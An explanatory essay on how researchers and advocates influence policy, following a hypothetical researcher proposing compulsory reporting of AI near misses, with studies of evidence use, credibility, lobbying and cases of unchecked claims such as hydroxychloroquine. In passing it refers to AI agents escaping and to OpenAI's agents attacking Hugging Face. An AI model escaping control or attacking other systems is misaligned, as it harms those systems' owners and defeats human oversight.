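Experiments can test what officials do with evidence once they have it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two in Brazil, covering 2,150 municipalities in total. The larger one concerned letters reminding people to pay their taxes, a cheap way to collect more tax that had worked in trials in several countries. At a 2016 convention for incoming mayors, the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about those trials. About 38% of those invited came, and each attendee received a short printed summary.

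Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 20. Since most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself raised adoption by only about four points. Tax officials in the treated municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, perhaps because mayors had passed on the printed summary.

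The mayors had good reasons to trust what they heard. Their own national association hosted the session with researchers from Columbia and Harvard, and the policy was neither expensive nor politically sensitive. Hjort and colleagues couldn't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

In the other experiment, 764 municipal officials could trade tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Large studies influenced them more than small ones, but by less than statistical theory would suggest. One study was about 11 times the size of another, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their minds at all.

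### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared people's reactions to new evidence with a standard statistical rule. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, or workshops the two banks ran. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers.

Under the rule, a person's new estimate equals the old estimate plus *k* times the difference between the finding and the old estimate. *k* is the old estimate's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the finding's variance, so a more uncertain finding should change the estimate less. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, and a study finds 5. If the official's estimate and the finding are equally uncertain, *k* is one half and the official should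 now expect 4 points. If the finding has three times the variance of the estimate, *k* is one quarter and the official should expect 3.5.

Participants departed from this rule in two ways. They changed their estimates more when a result was better than expected than when it was worse by the same amount, and they paid too little attention to margins of error. Together, these biases could lead them to expect almost 10% more from a programme than they would have by following the rule, with a margin of error 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. The two groups' biases did not differ significantly.

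Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news among Brazilian officials and didn't find it, so it may not be universal. Vivalt and Coville also found that people took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The mayors heard about a policy that researchers had tested repeatedly. Dana has no comparable trial of compulsory near-miss reporting to cite, so she can't say how many accidents it would prevent. Her proposal would also cost AI companies money and embarrass them, which gives them a reason to oppose it. We therefore can't infer much about her chances from a ten-point rise in the use of reminder letters.

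If the preference for good news also applied to AI safeguards, officials might more readily accept a company's evidence that its safeguards work than Dana's evidence that they fail. But Vivalt and Coville asked about aid programmes, and officials could react quite differently to a security threat. The finding about presentation is easier for Dana to use, since she only has to write "nine of the 40 incidents I checked" beside a percentage and its margin of error.

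The closest experiment on AI policy measured attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information, and those sent to a control group only described the think tank. Stories and expert information worked about equally well. Engagement (clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar) was 34% higher for stories and 28% higher for expert information than in the control group.

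One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important as expert information*). Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws. The emails went out in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI was a novelty. Dana could open her memo with one well-documented escape and put her figures after it, but clicks don't measure whether legislators would believe either.

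### Five sources of credibility

An official who can't test a proposal can look for reasons to trust its author, and credentials are the most familiar reason. A professorship shows that other specialists once judged someone competent, so the official doesn't have to. But credentials don't help an official choose between equally qualified people who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea.

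An institution's name can be just as unreliable a guide. *Translating evidence into policy*, a study of health policy in Nepal, quotes an interviewee who said that Nepali officials preferred the World Health Organization's estimates of disease to an American institute's, although both used the same methods. The WHO was a long-standing partner of the government. But in some studies that Oliver and colleagues reviewed, people considered the WHO unreliable. Dana's training in statistics should help when she counts incidents, but it gives an aide little reason to trust her view of how a company should isolate its test computers.

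Former employees can describe things outsiders haven't seen, which also makes their claims hard to check. Confidentiality rules may stop them from producing documents, and a company can say that they left with a grudge. Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI gave different reasons for his dismissal, and an outsider can't easily decide between them. An employee also sees only part of a company. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he had less direct knowledge of Anthropic's safety work. Inside knowledge also goes out of date, so a legislator who relies on a two-year-old account may write a rule for a procedure the company has since abandoned.

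A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not accept the loss it involves. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was a costly signal because he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. Somebody who only wanted attention could have got it by giving up much less. The signal is weaker if the person stands to gain as much as he gives up, perhaps through a book contract or a better job.

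Sincerity also doesn't make a claim true. The senior Democrat who told Axios that Coxon was wrong could still believe he was sincere. A costly signal requires giving up something valuable, and Dana has nothing valuable to give up. The closest she can come is to publish her data and calculations, so that anyone who wants to embarrass her can look for mistakes.

An official's quickest substitute for checking a claim is often an endorsement from someone they already trust. García Martínez found that MPs were readier to sign ControlAI's statement once colleagues they trusted had signed it. But the endorser may not have checked the claim either. If one MP studies the evidence and nine others sign because she did, the ten signatures reflect only one independent judgement. Endorsements can also put people off. A Republican aide might be less willing to read Dana's memo after learning that Bernie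 Sanders liked it.

Anyone can build a public record of forecasts, whatever their degree or former employer. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Dana gives an 80% chance that another AI company will disclose an escape by June. She scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if one does and 0.64 if none does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

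It takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. If Dana made 20 independent predictions at 80% and her probabilities were exactly right, she would still have about a one in five chance of getting 14 or fewer correct, so that result wouldn't be strong evidence that she was overconfident. Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Some of the most important claims, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone, can't be scored in time to help. Kokotajlo's team publicly graded its *AI 2027* predictions, but even perfect predictions about the speed of AI progress wouldn't show that the team knew how to write a good law.

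Few aides will look up Dana's Brier score or rerun her calculations, but a researcher they already trust might. An endorsement is worth more from someone who has checked her work than from someone who merely agrees with her. Her published data and scored forecasts are probably most useful for earning such endorsements.

### Whom an official calls first

Officials often have no time to assess anyone's credibility. Suppose an AI agent escapes, and a committee chair wants to know by evening whether the company had to report it. It is much easier for an aide to call someone who gave a clear answer to a smaller question last month than to search for experts, compare their records and hope that one replies. Who gets asked depends on whom the office already knows, so it may never hear a stranger's better answer. Kissinger, for example, already knew Meselson when he needed advice on biological weapons.

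Congressional offices ask for evidence when they have someone to ask. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a programme that introduces researchers to congressional offices. In a pilot on policy for children and young people, ten offices made 79 requests. A later randomised trial in Congress reported an effect on how lawmakers used research in legislation. Outsiders may find AI policy harder, because companies with a lot of money at stake are competing to answer the same questions. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes.

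Even the head of an AI company can lose a relationship with government officials. According to Hashim's newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had replaced CEO Dario Amodei in White House meetings by late June 2026, reportedly because officials found Amodei "too difficult to talk to".

García Martínez learned something about relationships when an MP offered to buy her a coffee before a short meeting that was already running late. She declined because the queue was long, but her colleague accepted. He explained afterwards that visitors who have time only for their own talking points seem to want to sell something and leave. She also recommends telling politicians when a question is outside one's expertise and how certain one is about everything else. An aide who has heard Dana admit that she doesn't know something has more reason to believe her other claims.

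*Individual and institutional capacity-building for evidence-informed health policy-making in Iran* summarizes a 2002 review, which warned that personal contact might also encourage officials to use research selectively. An official who has already made a decision can ask a friendly researcher for a study that supports it, so Dana could get such requests every week without changing any decisions.

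### Funding and friendships

Officials value independence in the researchers who advise them, along with competence and integrity, according to *Open science at the science–policy interface*. Independence can be hard to demonstrate in AI safety because the field is small and has few large donors.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said a wealthy network was steering Washington towards speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, and they pointed to the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Stanford Review made a similar accusation in 2026, when it described Coxon's resignation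 as part of a planned campaign.

Defenders reply that outside money openly supports much policy work. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and technology companies including Microsoft and Google helped pay for some of its AI fellows in 2023. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, because a donor whose grants are public is not hidden. As in Coxon's case, shared connections don't prove coordination.

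But disclosure doesn't make groups independent. A foundation's staff tend to support people whose arguments they find convincing, so the groups they fund may agree without coordinating, and may also make the same mistakes. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is *r*, together they are as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten groups are as informative as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

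Nobody knows how correlated AI safety groups' opinions are, and the formula applies equally to ten trade associations with the same members. Still, an aide who receives ten matching letters from groups with the same main donor should count them as far fewer than ten opinions and look at the evidence they cite. Who paid for a letter matters more when the letter rests on the writer's judgement than when the aide can check its claims.

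Dana has no donor, which may make a suspicious aide more willing to believe her. If she accepted a grant to study near misses full time, she would lose some of that advantage. She could limit the loss by naming the donor at the top of every memo and publishing her method before she knew the results.

### Critics who join AI companies

AI companies have hired many of the outside experts whom officials might otherwise consult. Celia Ford listed several in Hashim's newsletter in June 2026. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic jobs to join the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin also went to Google DeepMind.

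Dean Ball described his move to OpenAI as "going in". An employee may be able to ask a colleague about things an outsider has to work out from published documents. If the important decisions happen inside the companies, as Ball thinks, a critic who joins one may learn about them early enough to object.

Ford compared the hiring to the revolving door between government agencies and the industries they regulate. Her most worrying point is that the effect can begin before anyone changes jobs, because an expert who thinks a company might hire him already has a reason to be gentle with it. Some people also accuse the companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. Ford didn't think academics were perfectly independent either, since they have bad incentives of their own. She also found employees of the leading AI companies surprisingly willing to criticise their employers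 in public.

Hubinger's response to Coxon that September supports her last point. When he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he was speaking against his employer's interest, which made him easier to believe. Reassurance from a hired critic is harder to interpret. If an economist spends a year at an AI company and comes to think its plans are safer than he had feared, he may have seen good evidence, or he may have absorbed his colleagues' opinions. An official can't easily tell which, and the economist may not be able to tell either.

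Congress can still invite these experts to testify, but it will have to take into account who pays them. A committee that wants an economist with no ties to an AI company now has fewer to choose from. That may make its staff more willing to call someone like Dana, if they already know of her when they need a witness.

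## How often do such efforts fail, and how much credit belongs to one person?

Suppose 1,000 people try to change a policy and 10 of them succeed. Historians write about all 10 successes and about 10 of the 990 failures. Someone who reads those histories finds 20 attempts, half of which worked, and may conclude that a newcomer has an even chance, when the true success rate is 1%. Statisticians call this mistake survivorship bias.

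These numbers are invented, but historians do tend to choose cases this way, and even the failures they record are unusual. Leo Szilard's failure in 1945 is famous largely because he had succeeded in 1939. Biographers don't write about strangers who wrote to Roosevelt about some other danger and got no answer.

Survivorship bias also distorts the lessons people draw. If nine of the 10 successful people had spent years preparing, preparation would look decisive. But if 891 of the 990 unsuccessful people had prepared for just as long, the share would be 90% in both groups, and preparation would have made no difference. Meselson, Lemkin and Schrems had all done their work before their opportunities came, but many people who never got an opportunity may have done such work too.

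### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

To count failures fairly, researchers have to choose their cases before anyone knows how they will end. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) did this for lobbying in Washington. The team picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers who treat patients in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

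Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten of the 98 issues after two years, and on about six in ten after four. Among the changes that had occurred after four years, significant ones outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one. Lobbyists were still working on 87 of the issues after the first two years.

Money was a poor predictor of which side would win. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so on 47%, both close to chance. One reason is that rich and poor groups are often on the same side. In a dispute over cheap AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug industry's trade association faced ACT UP, a protest group that said it had no paid staff. But many other groups supported ACT UP, so the two sides were much more evenly matched than those two organisations were.

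A very large advantage in resources may still help. On 12 issues the side that wanted change had far more resources than its opponents, and policy changed on five of them. On seven issues the defenders of existing policy had the advantage, and policy changed on only one.

Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out, so a rich industry may need only to defend what it won years ago. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few entrenched groups can still get their way even when the two sides' total spending cancels out. The Progressive Policy Institute suggests that groups may need money to take part at all. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of lobbying research, rates the evidence as considerably worse than in other areas of social science, and puts only 60% confidence in the claim that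 the balance of lobbying for and against a proposal affects the outcome.

More encouragingly for Dana, policy changed about as often on obscure issues as on prominent ones, so a definition of a near miss could still be adopted even though few people care about it.

Nobody has calculated a success rate for lone researchers. Baumgartner's team could start from a list of lobbying organisations because American law requires them to report their lobbying, but a researcher can email a memo to a congressional aide without registering. A survey would miss many people who got no reply and moved on to something else.

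It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. If each memo had an independent 1% chance of changing a decision, a researcher who sent 69 of them would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher could truthfully report a success rate of 1% by counting each memo as an attempt, or about 50% by counting all 69 as one attempt.

Dana also can't use the figure of four issues in ten as one person's chance of success, because it describes issues rather than people. The average issue had 23 major participants, about 40% of them government officials. When policy changed, everyone on the winning side could claim a success, including people who had made no difference. The rate at which one outsider causes a change must be much lower than four in ten, but the study can't show how much lower.

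### Three setbacks in AI governance

The Center for AI Policy, which Akash Wasil helped to draft legislation for, wanted Congress to require audits of the most advanced AI models and to create an office that could block their release. With an average of about six staff, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, told potential donors that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found new money. It closed without getting its proposal into law.

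Green-Lowe blamed the closure on donors, who he said spent too much on research and too little on advocacy. He also said that three congressional offices had accepted his group's edits to their bills, and that those bills failed because that Congress passed almost nothing. Other people who knew the group thought it had hired too quickly and put some staff in jobs that didn't suit them. Green-Lowe's own account partly supports this, since he said the group began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and that most of them left soon after the first professionals arrived. Donors may therefore have doubted this group in particular as well as advocacy.

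Zach Stein-Perlman's project was closer to what Dana could do alone. He ran AI Lab Watch, a website and newsletter that compared AI companies' safety practices. According to the *AI Lab Watch* list of posts, between May 2024 and June 2025 he covered the trust that helps govern Anthropic, changes to two companies' safety frameworks, and the companies' reports on their own tests, which he thought mostly didn't support their claims. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he called a second website "approximately the only analysis" he knew of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. When a reader questioned his company scores, he replied in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that they were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute.

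The companies didn't have to answer him. He called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful" in a post, and a week later xAI had not replied, according to *AI Lab Watch* on Reletter, a directory of newsletters. In September 2025 he wrote that strong regulation was not under consideration and that every leading American AI company opposed it to some degree. Reletter listed no new issue for the next nine months.

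Stein-Perlman's work may have helped other critics of the companies, so it would be unfair to call it wasted. But if he was right that almost nobody else was doing it, his case shows that a person can be hard to replace and still have little visible effect on decisions. Dana would face the same problem with a public list of near misses, unless a regulator or journalist used it to demand answers.

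The third setback, a veto, led to a law. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Advocacy groups including Encode sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it targeted models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. Several large AI companies had lobbied against the bill, so he may have had other reasons too.

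Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest a better approach. In June 2025 they recommended more openness and a system for reporting incidents, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down.

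In October 2024, the campaign for SB 1047 would have counted as a failure. A year later it looked like a partial success, because the bill's veto had led to the experts' report that the new law, SB 53, drew on. California might have passed a law like SB 53 without the earlier fight, but probably later. SB 53's wording then spread, though this did not always help people who wanted strict rules. In December 2025 Transformer reported that New York's governor wanted to replace the whole text of her state's RAISE Act, another AI safety bill, with language from SB 53.

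### Would somebody else have done it?

Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out natural selection. In the spring of 1939, Joliot-Curie's group in Paris and Szilard and Fermi in New York both found that fission releases spare neutrons. The physicists had all read the same news from Berlin and could see which experiment to try next. Something similar happens in politics after a well-publicised accident. Soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a senator and a group of business leaders proposed that companies should report such incidents, and they didn't need Dana to point this out.

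Suppose a good definition of a near miss would add 10 percentage points to a reporting bill's chance of passing, and ten other people could each write one, with a 20% chance of doing so in time. If those chances are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Dana's definition then adds only about one percentage point, because somebody else would probably have supplied one. If only two other people could write one, the chance that neither does is 64%, and hers adds more than six points.

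But the chances may not be independent, so a task that many people could do may still go undone. All ten people may assume that one of the others is writing the definition, or all may depend on a donor who isn't interested. Green-Lowe describes a 2024 bill that would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers were. He considered it fairly uncontroversial and useful against bioweapons, yet his organisation was the only one listed as endorsing it.

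The best evidence on what happens when an important person is gone comes from medical and biological research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared 3,076 small research fields where they had worked with about 31,000 similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

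After a star scientist died, their collaborators published about 21% fewer articles in the field than the comparison would predict. Scientists who had not collaborated with the star published about 9% more. They far outnumbered the collaborators, so their extra articles fully made up for the loss within five years. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, not from among the star's established competitors. They drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

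These results support both sides of the argument about replaceability. The fields didn't shrink, so other people replaced the dead scientists' output. But the newcomers worked on different ideas, which means the stars had influenced the direction of research while they lived. This seems to have been mostly because outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in the field, not because the stars blocked grants or articles. Fewer outsiders seem to have entered fields where a star's former collaborators controlled access to funding or journals.

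Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings even to other sciences, so the findings are only suggestive about politics. One difference is that an aide may need a clause within days, while a field of biology can wait five years for newcomers.

The study also suggests a drawback that successful people may overlook. If Dana became the person every office called about near misses, other researchers, including some with better ideas, might leave the subject to her. Losing their work would reduce her counterfactual influence.

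Even if we knew each person's counterfactual influence, we would not know how to divide the credit. Suppose a clause passes only because Dana writes it, a senator sponsors it and an engineer convinces the committee that it will work. It would have failed without any one of them, so each can claim full credit, and the claims add up to 300%. Now suppose Dana and another researcher send the aide equally good clauses on the same day. Either clause would have been enough, so neither researcher made a counterfactual difference, even though one of their clauses became law.

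Economists sometimes divide credit by imagining people joining an effort in every possible order and counting how often each person's arrival completes it. This measure, the Shapley value, gives Dana, the senator and the engineer a third each, and the two researchers half each. It is a reasonable way to share out a prize, but to decide whether to spend a year on near misses, Dana should look at her counterfactual influence. If another researcher is about to send an equally good clause, she could do more by working on something else.

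### Speeding up a decision and causing it

Many of the people in these cases probably sped up a decision rather than caused it. Einstein and Szilard's letter may have advanced American reactor research by a year, and METR seems to have hastened safety frameworks that companies would have written eventually. As a hypothetical example, Dana's help could raise a reporting rule's chance of passing each year from 20% to 30%.

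| Years from now | Chance it has passed without Dana | Chance it has passed with Dana | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 2 | 36% | 51% | 15 points |
| 5 | 67% | 83% | 16 points |
| 10 | 89% | 97% | 8 points |
| 20 | 99% | 99.9% | 1 point |

The average wait falls from five years to three years and four months. Dana makes a sizeable difference to whether the rule has passed after five years, but almost none after 20, because by then it would nearly always have passed without her.

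An earlier rule can still matter a lot. If it takes effect 20 months sooner, regulators receive 20 more months of reports, and one of those might reveal a fault that would have caused a disaster. But if no AI agent escapes before the rule would have passed anyway, Dana has gained very little. Speed can also do harm. For example, an early investment helped DeepMind start sooner and intensified the competition that many of AI's critics feared.

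Other governments often copy the first version of a rule, so someone who speeds it up may also affect its content. If Dana's definition is ready this winter and goes into a federal bill, states may use it for years. She would then have changed more than the timing, even if Congress would have required some kind of reporting without her.

### Credit that nobody can check

Dated drafts and public letters record only part of what happens. Charbel-Raphael, who heads the French think tank CeSIA, thinks AI governance has too few advocates but also believes that much of the most effective work is private. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), he asks who persuaded Rishi Sunak to worry about AI, who got provisions on general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, and who negotiated the promises companies made in Seoul. He says about 70% of CeSIA's own work consists of things like memos and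 letters to a single policymaker, and guesses that perhaps 90% of policy work inside governments is largely invisible.

He gives one fairly specific example. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, was drafting a report on "red lines", things AI should never do. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on behaviour, which UNESCO's working group accepted. An outsider could check this by comparing dated drafts, if UNESCO released them.

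Most private claims are harder to test. Green-Lowe would not name the three offices that had accepted his group's edits, because doing so would have broken Washington's rules of discretion. Those rules are reasonable, since aides will stop talking to visitors they expect to boast about it. But Green-Lowe was also asking for money, and an organisation whose edits had achieved nothing could have made the same claim, so a donor who couldn't check it would have learned very little from it.

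Charbel-Raphael doesn't claim most of this hidden credit for himself. He says CeSIA wasn't in the room for the vast majority of the decisions on his list, and that he doesn't know who was responsible for many of them. A colleague objected that public pressure may have created the conditions in which insiders could act. Charbel-Raphael partly agreed, but said somebody still had to take the opportunity. Both could be right about the same decision, which would then have required both the campaigner and the private adviser.

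He measures success largely by counting how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, and he also reports a criticism of this method. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues that officials cite language they already found acceptable. A high count might therefore show that CeSIA had adapted to the officials rather than changed their minds. The UNESCO section is better evidence than a citation count, because CeSIA says the subject was largely missing before it intervened.

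The public record can overstate how often people succeed, but it can also understate it, because some successes stay private. If 10 of the 990 apparent failures in the opening example had quietly changed a policy, the true success rate would be 2% instead of 1%, and Dana might never learn whether she was one of those 10.

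## What has happened when unchecked claims reached decision-makers?

An outsider who changes a decision can also make it worse. In March 2020 a lawyer and a cryptocurrency investor posted a document online about a malaria drug, and fifteen days later the US government authorised the drug for emergency use against COVID-19. The drug didn't work. Two later claims about AI, both from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned out to be just as unreliable.

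### Hydroxychloroquine

James Todaro, the investor, had a medical degree but no longer practised. On March 11 he and Gregory Rigano, the lawyer, were discussing the new coronavirus on Twitter when Adrian Bye, a self-described philosopher living in China, told them that chloroquine would keep most people out of hospital. The next day, according to HuffPost's reconstruction of the exchange, Rigano announced that he was about to publish a peer-reviewed report.

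On March 13, he and Todaro published a Google document that no scientist had reviewed. Donovan, Nilsen and colleagues (2021) found in *Trading Up the Chain* that it contained no original research and that most of the studies it summarised were about other viruses. Todaro and Rigano claimed to have consulted medical schools at Stanford and in Alabama, and researchers at the National Academy of Sciences, but all three institutions told HuffPost they had no connection to the document. Todaro also credited a biochemist, Thomas Broker, and said he was at Stanford. Broker worked in Alabama and had not given permission to be credited, according to the University of Alabama's *Museum of America in the Pandemic Year, 2020*.

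The people who made the document famous knew little about medicine. On March 16 Elon Musk shared a link to it with his 40 million followers, and Good Morning America reported that interest on social media rose sharply only after that. Ben Thompson linked to it in Stratechery, a newsletter popular with technology executives. China Watch Canada's *Chloroquine May Fight Covid-19—and Silicon Valley’s Into It* (2020) reports that he admitted he was "wholly unqualified to comment" but repeated the claim about Stanford.

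On March 18 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson wrongly introduced Rigano as a Stanford adviser. Rigano said a French study had shown a "100% cure rate" and that the president could authorise the drug immediately. Carlson said he knew only what Rigano was telling him and that a 100% result was very unusual for any study. But he added, "I very much want to believe this," and called on the government to find out whether it was true, according to a transcript from Media Matters (2020).

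The French study existed, but it was small and badly flawed. Its lead author, Didier Raoult, counted only the twenty patients who had finished the treatment and left out others who had stopped taking the drug or died. Leaving out patients who die can make even a useless drug look like a cure. The journal eventually retracted the paper.

The day after Carlson's interview, President Trump told reporters that the drug "could be a game-changer" and ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to look into making it available, UPI (2020) reported. At the same briefing, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said he wanted to use the drug in a large clinical trial, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Touts Malaria Drug As Possible Virus Treatment*. A trial would have provided the check that everyone else had skipped, but it would have taken months.

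On March 28 the FDA authorised doctors to give the drug to some hospital patients who could not join a trial. The FDA's *Memorandum Explaining Basis for Revocation of Emergency Use Authorization* explains that the agency had to conclude only that the drug "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweighed the risks. BARDA, a federal agency that develops treatments for emergencies, had formally requested the authorisation. Its director, Rick Bright, later said that officials had pressed him to support the drug and demoted him for resisting. One of his objections was that some imported doses came from factories the FDA had not inspected, according to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020). The FDA replied that it had tested samples.

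Todaro and Rigano probably sped up the authorisation, but they weren't solely responsible for it. Doctors in China and South Korea had already recommended the drug, and several groups were studying it. Trump would probably have heard about it that spring anyway. But without the document and the false Stanford title, he might have heard about it from someone who described it as one of several drugs worth testing.

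People who hoped to protect themselves from COVID-19 bought so much of the drug that some lupus patients, who depend on it, couldn't get enough. One man died after swallowing a fish-tank cleaner he mistook for the medicine Trump had praised.

The clearest evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or to usual care alone. Of the 1,561 patients assigned to the drug, 27.0% died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if the drug saved any lives, it probably saved very few. The FDA withdrew its authorisation on June 15, after 79 days. In its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, the FDA said it had concluded that the drug was unlikely to be effective and noted serious heart problems among patients.

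### An MIT preprint on AI and scientific discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, about an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be*, he reported that researchers who used an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than those who didn't. He also reported that they enjoyed their work less.

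Economists and governments badly wanted to know whether AI would speed up science, and the paper gave a precise answer. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just won the Nobel Prize, called it "fantastic". His praise was more persuasive because he was known for doubting that AI would transform the economy. His colleague David Autor praised the paper too. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the findings, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*.

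The paper may also have reached Congress. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 report on generative AI and work among the documents connected with the case. The report came from the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for lawmakers. The listing doesn't show how heavily the report relied on the paper's findings, and nobody has identified a law or budget that changed because of them.

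A programmer trained in materials science was the first to raise doubts, according to ITC.ua's *Not sure about the veracity*. He asked MIT professors how the AI tool worked and how it had produced so much innovation. Acemoglu and Autor took their own concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February. On May 16, 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing the review's findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

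Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science". It had kept doing so during the three-month review, when readers could not have known that MIT doubted the data. The Congressional Research Service published its report midway through the review.

No one had checked whether the data were genuine. Economists can judge a paper's statistical methods by reading it, but the methods can be sound even when the data are made up. Journal reviewers might have missed the problem too, since they seldom contact the company that supplied the data. The programmer had an advantage because he knew enough about laboratories to ask whether the story made sense.

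### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays them. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues) attributed 80.83% of 2,811 recent ransomware attacks to groups that use AI. In the paper's summary this became "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", which is a much stronger claim, because a group might use a chatbot to correct the spelling in its emails but carry out the attack without AI.

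Their figure depended on very few judgements, because eight groups account for all 2,272 attacks they linked to AI. For four of the eight, including the two largest, they cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mentions AI. Without those four groups, the share falls from 81% to 20%. For another group, Akira, they cited a web page whose title warned of AI-driven attacks in 2025, although their count covered 2023 and 2024. Without Akira as well, the share falls to 9%. Some of these groups may have used AI, but the cited advisories provide no evidence that they did.

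Two of the four authors worked at MIT's business school, MIT Sloan. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells an AI system for measuring cyber risk. The paper ended by urging organisations to adopt AI for managing cyber risk. The lead author, Michael Siegel, also appears on Safe Security's Technical Advisory Board. His programme at MIT is a consortium that companies pay to join. Gooding, whose employer also sells security software, doesn't consider this unethical, but she thinks readers mistook MIT's name for a sign of independent review.

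The claim grew as others repeated it. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that AI had powered all 2,272 attacks. Yeo & Yeo, an advisory firm that writes for small businesses, extended the figure from ransomware to all malicious software in its headline *80% of Malware Is Powered by AI*.

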